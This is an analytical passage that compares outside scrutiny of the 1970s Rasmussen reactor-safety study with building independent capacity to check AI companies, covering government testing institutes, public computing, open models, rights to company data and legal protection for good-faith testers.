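After letters from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its other members came from Princeton, the California Institute of Technology, two national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute. One of them, Robert Budnitz, joined the NRC's staff the month before the group reported. Lewis told the NRC's chairman that the commissioners "never tried to influence us in any way".

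Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had "greatly understated" the possible error. They also found that the study was "inscrutable", which made it hard for other scientists to check, and that Rasmussen's team had sometimes ignored or evaded valid criticism. Still, they thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Their review did not confirm Kendall's charge, because the group had no reason to believe that Rasmussen had understated the risk itself, as Lewis explained on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

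In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the new policy, which required staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study. Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted. Lewis and colleagues, as outside reviewers, had already found that officials trusted the risk figure too much and were neglecting what Rasmussen had found about small leaks and human error.

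### What the outsiders had

The critics could force the AEC to release documents because it was a public body. Senators could demand its studies, and lawyers could credibly threaten to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The AEC's witnesses then had to answer questions chosen by their opponents during cross-examination.

The critics also needed people who could understand the answers. Universities taught physics and nuclear engineering, so professors such as Kendall and Lewis could read a reactor study without having worked for a reactor maker. Physics alone was not enough to assess accident risks. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, recounts how General Electric's first attempt to calculate them, in 1953, failed partly because its statisticians did not know reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. Money also mattered, because the AEC could cut a laboratory's budget but not that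 of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Creating the NRC helped because, unlike the AEC, it did not have to promote the industry and could admit an error more easily. But it had praised Rasmussen's study within a year of opening, and it ordered the review only after a congressman complained. Splitting up the AEC would probably have achieved much less without the other factors.

### Building the same capacity for AI

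A government technical team is the closest AI equivalent of the NRC's staff. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) argues that officials often lack the information to tell when they need to intervene, and proposes technical work to supply it. Britain has gone furthest. In 2023 it gave an initial £100 million to the team that became the AI Security Institute, which now tests leading models on networks it builds itself. The United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested Chinese models that anyone can download. Such teams must pay enough to attract specialists, and they need companies to agree to share their models. They can measure how well a model does research tasks, but neither team has a legal right to the records that show how much a company's research has sped up.

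Universities would need computing power, which Reuel and colleagues also list among the unsolved problems. In 2023 an American government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. A pilot has run since January 2024, partly on contributions from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but the state has yet to fund it. Britain's Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million, has about 5,400 advanced chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, a typical rate, they would take about a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, even if the machine did nothing else.

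That is enough for useful experiments on research automation. A university could find improvements with small training runs and check how many still worked in larger ones. The results would help show whether a shortage of computing power will slow automated research, which is one of the main uncertainties in the forecasts. They would not show how often the companies' own small experiments succeed.

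Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let researchers repeat one another's work. A team can give several generations of models the same research problems and publish everything, for tens of thousands of dollars if the problems are small. Researchers can't tell from the weights alone how a company made a model, so in 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build models with published data and code. Like the tests on the nine-inch core, experiments on open models could expose a mistaken assumption about automated research, but they wouldn't show what happens inside a leading company, where the models are stronger and the experiments far larger.

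### Rights to data and protection for testers

Only a legal right to company data would give outsiders direct access to the internal records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes that governments collect some of its metrics in confidence, including how companies divide their computing power and how much they rely on AI for high-stakes decisions. Companies would have to collect these figures in the same way, and governments would need secure systems and staff who could spot misleading entries. The European Commission can already demand documents, and California receives short summaries, but neither has a standard set of such figures.

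Researchers outside government could also have a right to company data. Under Europe's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society, and detailed rules for this took effect in October 2025. The law was written for social networks and search engines, and it gives nobody a right to an AI developer's experiment logs. Even with such a right, researchers would not see anything the company had not recorded, such as an employee's reasons for abandoning an idea. METR filled some of these gaps at Anthropic through interviews.

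Protecting outside testers would cost the least. A company's terms of use may let it close the account of someone who tries to defeat a model's safeguards, even if they plan to report the flaw. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked companies to promise not to ban or sue people who do this in good faith, and more than 350 people signed a letter in support. Later that year the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting some of this research from one part of copyright law. Europe's code of practice forbids retaliation against some evaluators, but it binds only the companies that sign it. American testers still depend mostly on company policies and prosecutors' restraint.

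Legal protection for researchers would need a way to exclude criminals who claim to be researchers. It would help most with biological and cyber dangers, because testers can learn a lot about these from a product on sale. It would do little for research automation, which testers can't study without access to the company's internal systems.

### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear critics fought a government agency, while AI's critics face private companies. The Freedom of Information Act covers a developer's records only if the government already has them, and even then it exempts trade secrets. Reactor makers also had secrets, but a utility could not run a reactor without giving regulators a safety analysis of it. American developers don't need a comparable licence to train or use a model.

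Knowledge of reactors also stayed useful for longer than knowledge of AI does. Universities taught reactor physics, and a student who learned it in 1965 could still use it in 1979. The Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, which started up in 1969, ran until 2018. Lewis's group could therefore report three years after Rasmussen on reactors that were still running near people's homes. Universities teach machine learning, but the methods that matter most to leading companies are often trade secrets that change within months. A professor who left a company two years ago may be able to read its records but not recognise the methods in them.

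Wider disclosure could also make the danger worse by speeding up rivals, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's report. The AEC could not have made this argument about its failed cooling tests, because the results gave people a reason for caution. Competitors can learn from even a single number that an approach works and is worth the money. Reuel and colleagues accept that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure.

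Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of this problem. Chan and colleagues also suggest publishing industry-wide totals, but this protects companies less than it appears to. If only three companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the sum of the other two.

Releasing the records after a delay might work better. If methods change within months, the leading companies should learn little about their rivals' current work from year-old records. Companies more than a year behind could still learn from them, so the details of training might have to stay secret for longer. The other records would come out too late to affect the release of the model they described, but university researchers could use them to check what the company had told the public at the time.
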